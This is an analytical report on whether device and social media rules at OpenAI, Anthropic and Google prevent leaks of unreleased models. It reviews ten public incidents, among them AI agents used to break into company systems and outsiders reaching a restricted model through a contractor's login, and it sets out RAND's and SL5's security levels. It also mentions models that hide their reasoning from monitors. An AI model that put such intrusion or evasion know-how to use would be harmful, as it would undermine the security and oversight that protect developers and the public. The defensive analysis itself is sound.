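# Device and social media rules for staff at AI developers, and whether they stop leaks of unreleased models

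## What the rules protect, and the terms used

After AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model, only their own staff can use it for some time. Employees test the model, work with it and argue over when, or whether, to sell it. It is an unreleased model until the developer makes it available to the public. To keep confidential information from outsiders, developers restrict what the people around such a model may do with their phones and laptops, which messaging apps they may use for work and what they may post online.

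The rules protect four kinds of secrets: model weights; architecture and training methods; the existence, abilities and release date of a model; and business plans. These have little in common, so a rule that protects one, such as a file of a trillion weights, may do nothing to protect another, such as a launch date.

### Four kinds of secret

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, which a thief avoids. Many of the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests are also in the weights, so a thief can remove them and pass the altered model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes potential thieves ranging from amateur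 hackers to nation-states, none of whom would face the legal and commercial pressures that push a developer towards caution. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one on sale, and possibly harder. But an unreleased model is more valuable to a thief if it is more capable than anything on the market.

Architecture is the internal design of a model, and training methods are the procedures that turn data and computing power into weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of secret for RAND, a US research organisation. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of nearly three in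 a year, so a company that obtained a year's worth of someone else's methods could in principle train an equal model with that much less computing. Someone who steals weights gets one model that is ready to run, whereas a stolen method can be used in every model the thief trains later. The RAND researchers' example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and their judgements steer further training. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have made each of their later models much more useful.

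A stolen training recipe is worth little without the computing, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief can still sell it to someone who has them. Other researchers may also find the same method independently, so secrecy only delays competitors. The delay may last years for some methods and only weeks for others, and the developer has to guess how long. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk write in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* that an AI company's trade secrets could spare a competitor "years and billions of dollars", but this is only a law firm's round figure.

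Rivals and foreign states have an obvious interest in designs and methods, but safety researchers outside the companies want to know about them too. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that record for signs of trouble. A model designed to do more of its reasoning without writing it out would leave less to read. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique of this sort in Astra, its newest model; Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores* gives its name as "recurrent depth". According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" and also raised concerns about an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. The technique's name alone can therefore matter to a competitor, who might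 copy the technique, and to a safety researcher, who might object to it. Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks.

The rules also protect the fact that a model exists, what it can do and when it will go on sale. Journalists want this information badly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report in the news outlet Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. Investors want it too. World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, citing a New York Post story, reports that Miao Hong, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, has repeatedly seen people approach staff at AI companies for inside information. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and once a company's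 shares trade, early news of a release is worth money to whoever hears it. A leak could plausibly prompt a rival to launch earlier and weaken the developer's control over what customers and regulators hear first, but I would not put a figure on either harm. Learning a release date does not enable anyone to build or run a model, and the public may benefit from a leak that reveals a danger.

Business plans include deals, funding, hiring, prices and the strategy for bringing models to market. Rivals want them, and so may governments that invest in the developer or compete with it. A competitor who knows the terms of a deal can try to offer better ones. Much of this material exists only in conversation. According to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, US prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of planting a hidden recorder in an executive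 conference room, and OpenAI reported no sign that he had improperly accessed weights or source code.

### Why size matters

If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and each takes one byte of storage, its weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending them over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours. If someone can describe a training method in a message of 1,000 characters, that message is a billion times smaller than the weights.

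| What leaves the company | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | about 22 hours | about 93 days |
| A long design document with diagrams | 10 megabytes | just under 1 second | 80 seconds |
| A text message that describes a method | 1 kilobyte | less than a thousandth of a second | less than a hundredth of a second |

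Anthropic used this difference in May 2025, when it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A copy in progress shows up as unusual traffic, which security systems can block. The company called these controls preliminary and expected to reach limits so low that even a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to finish before being detected. At one megabit a second, as in the last column, defenders would have three months to notice the copying, while the text message would be delayed by only a fraction of a second.

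The arithmetic depends on its assumptions. At 10 gigabits a second, copying the terabyte takes about 13 minutes. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a storage drive, so a ban on removable drives helps to protect weights too. Some methods are also large, and a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

But many valuable methods can be explained briefly. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An employee can also remember such an idea without copying any files. Limits on outgoing data therefore suit model weights, while rules on phones, posts and conversation mainly concern methods, news of coming models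 and business plans.

### Leaks, theft and lawful reports

A leak is any unauthorised transfer of confidential information to outsiders, whether deliberate or accidental. The person responsible may have been authorised to see the material, but not to share it. An insider is an employee or contractor with authorised access who causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. Insiders' aims vary a good deal, and a rule that works on one may be useless against another.

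Staff can leak secrets by accident, for example by saying too much at a conference or working on a train with the screen in view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, who ranked human intelligence (getting secrets out of people) as the most serious category of threat. The specialists also counted careless talk by employees among the major risks. These are expert opinions about what could happen, not a count of incidents, but they fit the size example, since a smaller secret is easier to let slip.

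An employee who deliberately leaks to the press may be alarmed about a model, have a grievance against a manager or enjoy having inside information. The leaker usually stays in the job and hopes nobody finds out, whereas someone who steals for a rival often plans to leave. Counihan and colleagues describe a series of recent lawsuits in which AI companies accuse former staff of taking model-related secrets in their last days at work, hiding the traces and moving straight to a competitor.

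Espionage is the secret collection of information for someone else, usually a foreign state. It can be hard to distinguish from theft for a rival. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with four counts of theft of trade secrets. They alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two start-ups in China, one of them his own, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. One document prosecutors obtained mentioned a computing platform suited to China's "national conditions". Unlike a careless colleague, a spy has help and a reason to persist, so a rule that stops an honest mistake may only slow a spy down.

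A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law allows despite a duty of confidentiality. It can contain the same facts as a leak, but whether it is protected depends on who receives it, what it concerns and the local law. A rule that forbids staff to discuss a model with any outsider would, as written, forbid lawful reports too. An employer and an employee may also disagree about whether any confidential information was shared at all. OpenAI and three safety researchers disagreed about this after it dismissed them, on 1 October 2026 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

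### Devices, compartments and channels

A personal device is a phone, computer or wearable that a staff member owns and the employer does not administer. A managed device is one whose settings, software and logs the employer controls, so the security team can block an app on it or see afterwards which files someone copied. A phone-free room is one where personal devices are not allowed.

A compartment is a group of named people who alone may see or discuss a project. OpenAI calls its version a tent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the effect of compartments with an invented company, where a researcher who selects training data asks a colleague on another team how a new training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Neither means any harm, but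 anyone who breaks into one of those accounts now has the recipe. Under an informal need-to-know rule, the other team's leader sends her a summary of the part that affects her work. In a stricter version, each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and software logs whatever passes between compartments. At OpenAI, anyone who could access the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to former employees and others cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

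Data-loss prevention is software that checks for confidential material leaving managed devices or networks, and blocks or reports it. It can catch a file being sent to a private email account, but it cannot detect someone photographing the screen with a personal phone.

An approved channel is a messaging or file-sharing tool that the employer permits for work and can usually record. Off-channel communication is work communication on a tool that the employer has not approved and cannot record. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Signal, an encrypted messaging app whose messages can delete themselves, was not an approved channel at the company. One of the dismissed researchers told the Wall Street Journal that disappearing messages were ordinary good security practice in Silicon Valley. Mint carried both remarks. Displacement is the movement of messages or leaks to another route when an employer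 closes one. It is the main reason to distrust a simple count of blocked messages, because the count can rise while as much information gets out as before.

### The price of stricter rules

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match sets of protections to five levels of attacker. The middle level, for insiders and organised criminals, includes data-loss prevention and a ban on personal devices for AI research, and they expect staff to feel the constraint. The next level up, for leading state agencies, adds social media policies, reviews of publications, limits on travel and remote work, and secure research areas that no outside device may enter. Their specialists mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but split over whether the need justified the expense. The levels are a judgement of what a defence would probably require, and include no data on leaks at companies that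 adopted them.

Developers have reasons to hesitate, including slower research. According to NDTV, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Staff also give up some privacy and freedom to speak, and outside safety researchers may lose the conversations through which they learn what the companies are building. The question is which leaks rules on staff can prevent, and what is lost in exchange.

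## How information about unreleased models has got out

Ten leaks and break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became public between March 2024 and October 2026 in enough detail to compare. In three, the company published its own material by mistake. Three were break-ins by outsiders, and one involved a contractor's login. In another, an employee copied files, and in the other two somebody talked to reporters.

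A rule on staff can only stop leaks that pass through what it restricts, so the route of a leak matters as much as its content. Personal-device rules keep personal devices away from confidential work, and social media rules limit what staff post and what they discuss with people online.

### Publishing mistakes

In March 2026, anyone with some technical knowledge could read close to 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026), an article in Fortune. The system Anthropic used to run its website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some. Many of the files were discarded banners and logos, but they also included drafts of a blog post announcing Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet told the public about. Two security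 researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, examined the files. Fortune told Anthropic about the files on 26 March, and the company then closed public access to them.

According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the drafts that it had finished training the model, that the model belonged to a new tier above Opus, its most powerful line until then, and that it scored far higher than Opus in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The company feared a wave of models that could attack software faster than defenders could repair it, and it planned to give defenders access first. The drafts existed in two versions that differed only in the model's name, Mythos or Capybara, except that the Capybara version still had Mythos in its subtitle, according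 to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Another file described a private retreat in the English countryside, where the heads of European companies would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and try unreleased features of Claude.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the files early drafts that did not involve the company's core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That was fair with respect to weights and training methods, but Fortune determined when Anthropic confirmed the model's existence. A website system that kept uploads private by default would have helped, but a ban on phones or social media posts could not have, because no staff member sent the drafts to anyone.

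Apple made the same kind of mistake in 2018, when it left the names of new iPhones in a public file on its website hours before their launch. Nolan expects AI coding tools to make such files easier to find, since they can search an entire document store for patterns a person might miss.

Five days after the Mythos story, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software. A routine release included about 500,000 lines of the code in roughly 1,900 files, apparently because someone had uploaded the original code instead of only the finished program, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). Chaofan Shou, an outside researcher, quickly found the code. Within hours people were copying and examining it on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000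 lines of its own source code* (2026).

The release contained the code for the harness, the software around a model that directs its use of other tools and limits its behaviour, but no model weights. A competitor could study the code to improve its own harness. Axios also reported dozens of features that appeared complete but that Anthropic had not yet shipped. In the code, Paz found further evidence of a coming model called Capybara, and he guessed that Anthropic would sell a fast and a slow version. Because the draft posts had already come out, outsiders could take the name as confirmation that a launch was on the way.

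Paz thought that somebody had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this and blamed human error in packaging. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, and taking that code down did not stop the mistake from recurring. On either account, the remedy again lies in the release process rather than in rules about staff phones.

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI mistakenly offered some paying customers the unreleased GPT-5.5 for a short time, in the menu where users of Codex, its coding tool, choose a model. The customers also saw other internal names, including "arcanine" and several versions of "glacier-alpha", according to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site. Some ran GPT-5.5 before it disappeared, and one reported that it had solved in three minutes a problem he had been stuck on for four hours. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date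 Looks Set for Today* repeated the story but drew on PiunikaWeb, so it is not independent confirmation.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 within two days, so that part of the leak did little harm. Some users suspected that the leak was a deliberate tease, but their only evidence was the convenient timing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had practically announced the launch date himself, so a social media rule for junior staff would not have kept it secret. When a user on X promised to buy a subscription if OpenAI launched the model that Thursday, Altman replied with a saluting emoji.

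### A contractor's login

Anthropic at first limited Mythos to about 40 large companies, which got access in April 2026 so that they could repair their software before attackers exploited the flaws, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had begun using the model on the day Anthropic announced this plan, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg's reporters relied on one unnamed person and on documents they had seen.

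One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used that member's login and information made public by a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. The group apparently used the model for harmless tasks and attacked nobody. Anthropic said it was investigating. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

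The group gained use of the model but, as far as anyone has reported, not its weights or training methods. This may be worse than a leaked design when the model's maker worries about its hacking abilities, because a user needs no computing power or engineers to benefit. Limits on outgoing data like those Anthropic introduced in 2025 could not have stopped the group, because a user receives only answers, which contain little data.

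If the contractor's account worked on any computer, a rule that admitted only managed devices would have made it much harder for the rest of the group to use. A social media rule could also have helped, because the contractor belonged to a private chat group with the people who went on to use the model. Either rule would have had to cover contractors. A rule written only for employees would not have applied to this contractor, or to staff at the companies that were testing Mythos with Anthropic's permission.

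### Break-ins

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's Slack, where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to a Reuters summary of a New York Times report, carried by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2024). Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* adds that they did not inform law enforcement either.

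The hacker took details about GPT-4, according to a later Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. OpenAI had released that model in March 2023, so it may already have been on sale when the hacker read about it, although the company kept its design secret. OpenAI said in its defence that the hacker had seen only the channels open to the whole company. If so, the model's weights were probably safe, but everything staff had written in those channels was exposed. Limiting each channel to the staff who needed it would have left the hacker with less to read. Judging by what is public about the case, a ban on personal phones would have made no difference.

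The break-in of July 2026 began on OpenAI's public user forum. Three researchers from a security company, Hacktron AI, found a flaw in the forum's software, which another company supplies, and used it to get into some users' accounts. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that several of those users worked at OpenAI. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model. One version failed at the decisive step, but Anthropic released a stronger one that night, and the researchers succeeded the next day. The job took less than three days with Claude, and Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimated that it would have taken him two or three months alone.

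The team used one employee's account to reach the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. According to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, they proposed a single harmless change there and stopped, without reading the source code. They had spent under $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward, as Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports. How much a less scrupulous intruder could have learned is disputed. The researchers thought they could have gone on to Slack and email. OpenAI told Reuters, in an investigation carried by NDTV, that the repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access.

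According to Plumb, a single compromised account matters more now partly because companies let AI coding agents read large parts of their code for long periods, which helps the agents work better. An intruder who takes over an employee's account may also get the agent's access. The size and complexity of OpenAI's code used to discourage some attackers, but an AI agent can sift through it.

A rule about online accounts might have helped a little in the Hacktron case, which did not involve phones. Some employees used the public forum with accounts that they had also connected to internal email and other work tools. A social media policy could have required separate accounts for public forums, which would have left the intruders fewer connections to follow. OpenAI would still have had to repair the flaw, which also exposed its customers.

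In October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a startup that sells AI-driven cybersecurity, gained access to internal Anthropic information. Its researchers tried for a few days and failed, then used AI agents, which succeeded in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and personnel work. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

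The two companies give different accounts, both reported by Infobae, and each has a commercial interest in how the story is told. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but denied that it had reached code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and concealing part of what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. The most useful assessment comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the software company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

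The transcripts matter for phone rules because a developer can ban phones from a meeting and still have software transcribe it. If the transcript is stored in a system with weaker protection than the room, the conversation could leak despite the ban.

Infobae's writer concludes that every AI laboratory is in effect two companies, one that guards its models closely and one that handles salaries and chat on the same software as any ordinary business, and that intruders come in through the second. The Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins fit that description well. The writer also argues that laboratories in a race will always put spending on the next model ahead of spending on the security of their sales software. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that this is not always true. In August 2026, after the Hacktron break-in and an attack by its own AI agents on the company Hugging Face, it moved a quarter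 of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources in NDTV.

### An employee who copied files

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, on 29 January 2026. Prosecutors had added to the original four counts, and the jury found him guilty on all 14, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. He had taken thousands of pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents concerned Google's technology for AI chips, which Ding wanted for a start-up in China. The jurors reached their verdict in three hours, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.

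The case is therefore only indirectly relevant to unreleased models. Companies train their models on chips, and better chip technology would help with many models, released or not.

Data-loss prevention on managed devices is the control designed to stop uploads like Ding's. Making him leave his phone at the door or restricting what he posted would not have prevented them. The amount he took also made him easier to convict, because a thief who wants thousands of pages has to copy files rather than memorise them, and copying can leave records for investigators.

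### Talking to reporters

Mint reported that an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation within weeks of The Information's story about the technique behind Astra. The company later dismissed three safety researchers, who deny sharing anything confidential. Nobody has shown publicly who told The Information about the technique, or whether that person did so by phone, by laptop or in person.

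The story may have had many possible sources, because some workers at AI companies had spent the summer discussing efforts to build models that write down fewer of their intermediate steps. A developer investigating such a story has to separate what its staff revealed from what a well-connected reporter could have pieced together.

By late March 2026, reporters had also learned that OpenAI was preparing an earlier model, codenamed Spud, and had finished pretraining it, which is the first and usually the longest stage of training. They also knew that Altman had promised inside the company that the model could "really accelerate the economy". The Decoder passed the report on. An employee can repeat a remark like that from memory. Somebody senior may also have been happy to see it in print, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public.

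A personal-device rule could have had some effect on these two stories, because it makes it harder to message a reporter from the office or to photograph a document that would convince a doubtful editor. But an employee can still describe the technique or repeat the remark over dinner. A rule against unapproved contact with the press also covers that conversation, although the company will usually find it hard to discover.

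### Counting the cases

The last two columns of the table give a judgement about each case. "Possibly" means that the rule applies to some plausible version of events, even if the leak might have happened anyway.

| Route | Case | What got out | How it came to light | Personal-device rule | Social media rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing mistake | Mythos drafts, March 2026 | Name, abilities and release plan | Outside researchers and a reporter | No | No |
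| Publishing mistake | Claude Code, March 2026 | Product code and unshipped features | An outside researcher | No | No |
| Publishing mistake | GPT-5.5 in Codex, April 2026 | Names of several models, brief use of one | Customers | No | No |
| Contractor | Mythos, April 2026 | Use of the model | An unnamed person told Bloomberg | Possibly | Possibly |
| Break-in | OpenAI's Slack, 2023 | Staff discussions, details of GPT-4 | A newspaper, in July 2024 | No | No |
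| Break-in | Hacktron and OpenAI, July 2026 | Access to staff accounts and a code store | The intruders | No | Possibly |
| Break-in | Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff messages, meeting transcripts, salaries | The intruders, and in part Anthropic's monitoring | No | No |
| Employee theft | Linwei Ding and Google, charged in March 2024 | Thousands of pages on AI chips | Criminal charges | No | No |
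| Reporters | Spud, March 2026 | Progress of training, a remark by Altman | A news report | Possibly | Possibly |
| Reporters | Astra, September 2026 | A design technique | A news report | Possibly | Possibly |

Counted generously, a personal-device rule could have applied to three of the ten cases, and a social media rule to four. Nobody has shown publicly that a member of staff used a personal phone or laptop to take the secret out in any of the ten. If "device rule" also includes controls on employer-managed computers, Ding's case brings the device count to four. Adding the case of the OpenAI engineer who allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room would make it five of eleven, but nobody has said publicly what the recorder picked up, if anything.

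To prevent the other cases, Anthropic needed a website system that keeps drafts private by default and a check on what goes into a software release. OpenAI needed to keep internal models out of a customer menu. Both needed tighter limits on what one stolen account or one supplier's software can reach. A phone ban alone would not prevent most of the events of 2026 from happening again.

These ten leaks are only the ones that became public, so they do not show that seven in ten of all leaks have nothing to do with personal devices. Leaks by some routes are much more likely to become public than others. Strangers find files that a company publishes itself, and prosecutors announce their convictions. Hacktron and Cathedral had good reason to publicize their break-ins, since a successful one is good publicity for a security company. A spy who used the same flaws would have kept quiet. According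 to Infobae, Anthropic has no indication that anyone else used the flaws Cathedral found, but that does not rule it out.

In OpenAI's Slack case, a newspaper reported the break-in about 15 months after executives told staff about it at a meeting, and without the newspaper's two sources the public might still not know. Other break-ins from 2025 and 2026 may become public later, or never. Nine of the ten cases in the table concern OpenAI or Anthropic, which reporters and security researchers watch closely, so the absence of other developers doesn't show that they leak less.

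Conversations are probably the most under-counted kind of leak. A single article can draw on many disclosures, as the Axios report with its more than two dozen sources may have done, and a conversation that never reaches a reporter leaves no public trace.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the table. Suppose developers had 100 leaks, 80 through conversations and 20 through publishing mistakes. If the public learned of 2% of the conversations and 90% of the mistakes, it would hear of about 2 conversations and 18 mistakes. Conversations would then make up less than a tenth of the leaks the public knew about, despite being 80% of all leaks.

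Nobody knows the real percentage of leaks that happened by each route. Rules about phones and other devices would not have prevented all the hidden cases, since some must be break-ins over the network and many of the hidden conversations will have taken place face to face.

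## Choosing whom to restrict and writing the device rules

Most people at a large AI developer cannot copy model weights, and many know nothing about how the next model works, so a company-wide phone ban would mostly burden people who have little to leak. It is better for a developer to work out what each person can access before writing rules for phones and laptops.

Computer permissions identify only some of the people who could leak. An engineer with an account on the training machines may be able to reach the weights. A press officer without such an account may know a launch date six weeks early, and an assistant who books meeting rooms may guess which deal is about to close. In the Mythos case, outsiders used a login belonging to someone at a contractor. A developer that sorted people by job title or employer would probably have put all of these people except the engineer in its lowest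 group.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND set out five levels of security for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted them in July 2026 to cover designs and training methods. A developer at a given level should be able to stop most attempts by an attacker with a certain number of people, amount of time and budget. The table shows the adapted levels, with the measures most relevant to devices and staff.

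| Level | Attacker | Devices | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that watches important machines for break-ins | Password rules and a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, central administration of phones, a list of permitted browser add-ons | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
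| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | No personal devices for AI research, no USB drives, limits on screen captures | Formal compartments, screening of new hires, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a state behind them, a year, up to $10 million | No outside devices and no wireless internet in secure areas | Searches at the exit, travel approval, remote work only from approved places, compulsory holidays |
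| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated systems in rooms built to the US standard for secret intelligence | Government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 4 also does everything in the rows above. The list includes compulsory holidays because they make a colleague take over the absent person's work for a while, and that colleague may notice something wrong.

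Level 3 covers both insiders and criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same. A developer that worries mainly about its own staff should therefore start there. At level 3, researchers may not work on personal phones but may still carry them. They have to leave their phones outside the room only at level 4, which is for developers that expect a foreign intelligence service to take an interest in them.

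A developer can choose different security levels for different assets. It might protect weights at level 4 and methods at level 2 if it thought thieves wanted the weights more. At level 2 and above in the 2024 scheme, the developer keeps weights on servers and never on laptops. Rules for staff laptops therefore protect weights only indirectly, by guarding the logins to those servers, though the laptops may still be full of code, notes and plans.

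The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They began to disagree at levels 4 and 5, over soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some specialists from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential against a hostile state. The intelligence specialists may know about attacks that the others have never seen, or they may be used to employers that rarely worry about cost.

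### The draft standard for level 5

A nonprofit task force has begun to turn the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5), into detailed requirements. It published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though according to the acknowledgments, being listed does not mean endorsement. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, special hardware and staff vetting.

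Under the draft, a developer gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at the bottom to custody of model weights at the top. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The developer rechecks staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The obligations differ more between levels. Staff at the two lowest levels sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. At the third they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at the fourth they also give notice of travel. Custodians of weights accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

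Protected work happens in Red Zones, which are rooms or buildings with sound-damping walls, no windows where safety codes allow it, and double doors that stop one person from following another in. The draft requires all equipment to be wired and permits no wireless devices, which excludes any ordinary phone, even one that the developer owns and manages.

Two authorised people must be in a Red Zone at all times, and only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort. A critical computer operation on the weights also requires two people, one to carry it out and one to approve it, and at least one of them must be a weight custodian. Thiergart and colleagues justify these rules partly on the grounds that a company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so it should plan for the possibility that a vetted employee is working for someone else.

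The weights are kept in Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated systems inside the protected network. A physical limit on outgoing data makes it hard to copy the weights out even if other defences fail. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code on the spot. In the rest of the protected network, researchers can try out new code quickly in confined environments. This division is sensible because most experiments don't need direct access to the weights of the most valuable models.

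The staffing rule is harder to defend. People can use the protected network only inside a Red Zone, where anyone below the highest sensitivity level needs a continuous escort. Taken literally, the rule requires a laboratory with 300 researchers on the network either to vet them all as if they were weight custodians or to pay custodians to escort them. Vetting them all would give up most of the benefit of having five levels. Thiergart and colleagues ask for outside help with several open questions, including whether private vetting can ever be good enough, and they should add this problem to the list.

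The draft does not describe existing laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology, on its project page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, puts current best practice at AI developers below level 5 and expects developers to automate AI research before they reach that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to close the gap, covering staff and buildings as well as hardware and software.

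### What the industry's own body recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, asks for much less. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices draws on member companies' publications and on talks with their security experts. To limit harm by insiders, the Forum recommends that companies give staff only the access their work requires and make two or more administrators cooperate on critical tasks. It also recommends accurate records of who has access to what, labels on sensitive material, staff training, and software that logs what people do and flags anything unusual.

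The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that a company check both the person and the device before trusting a connection, even one from inside the office network. If Anthropic's systems had checked the contractor's computer as well as the login, the group that used Mythos would also have needed an approved machine. The brief makes no recommendation on personal phones, so a developer could follow all of it and still let people photograph their screens. It therefore works better as a minimum for the whole company than as a policy for the people closest to an unreleased model.

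### What each device control does

The security team can keep a managed laptop's disk encrypted and cancel its keys if somebody loses the laptop. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add limits on printing, screen captures and copying text into unapproved programs. These measures protect code, design documents and logins.

A break-in at LastPass, a company that stores passwords, is a good argument for managed machines. According to RAND, the intruders first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, one that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. They installed a program that recorded the employee's typing, then used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. The employee did not intend to leak anything, so a confidentiality agreement would not have helped. A managed laptop with current software would have closed that route,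 though it would not stop a person from reading the screen and remembering it.

Many employers use work profiles instead of buying everyone a second phone. A work profile is a separate section of a personal phone. The employer manages the apps inside it and can erase them, but can't see the owner's photos or private messages. This suits email and calendars, which hold launch dates and business plans. It doesn't control the rest of the phone, including the camera, so it can't stop anyone from photographing a whiteboard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would go further for research staff and either require an approved email app or keep work email off phones altogether.

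Blocking outgoing connections works best for protecting large files. An ordinary office network blocks only known bad addresses, while a stricter one blocks every address that isn't on an approved list, so a program can't send weights to an unknown server. But an employee could still describe a training method in one short message to an approved address, and a personal phone with its own mobile connection bypasses the office network.

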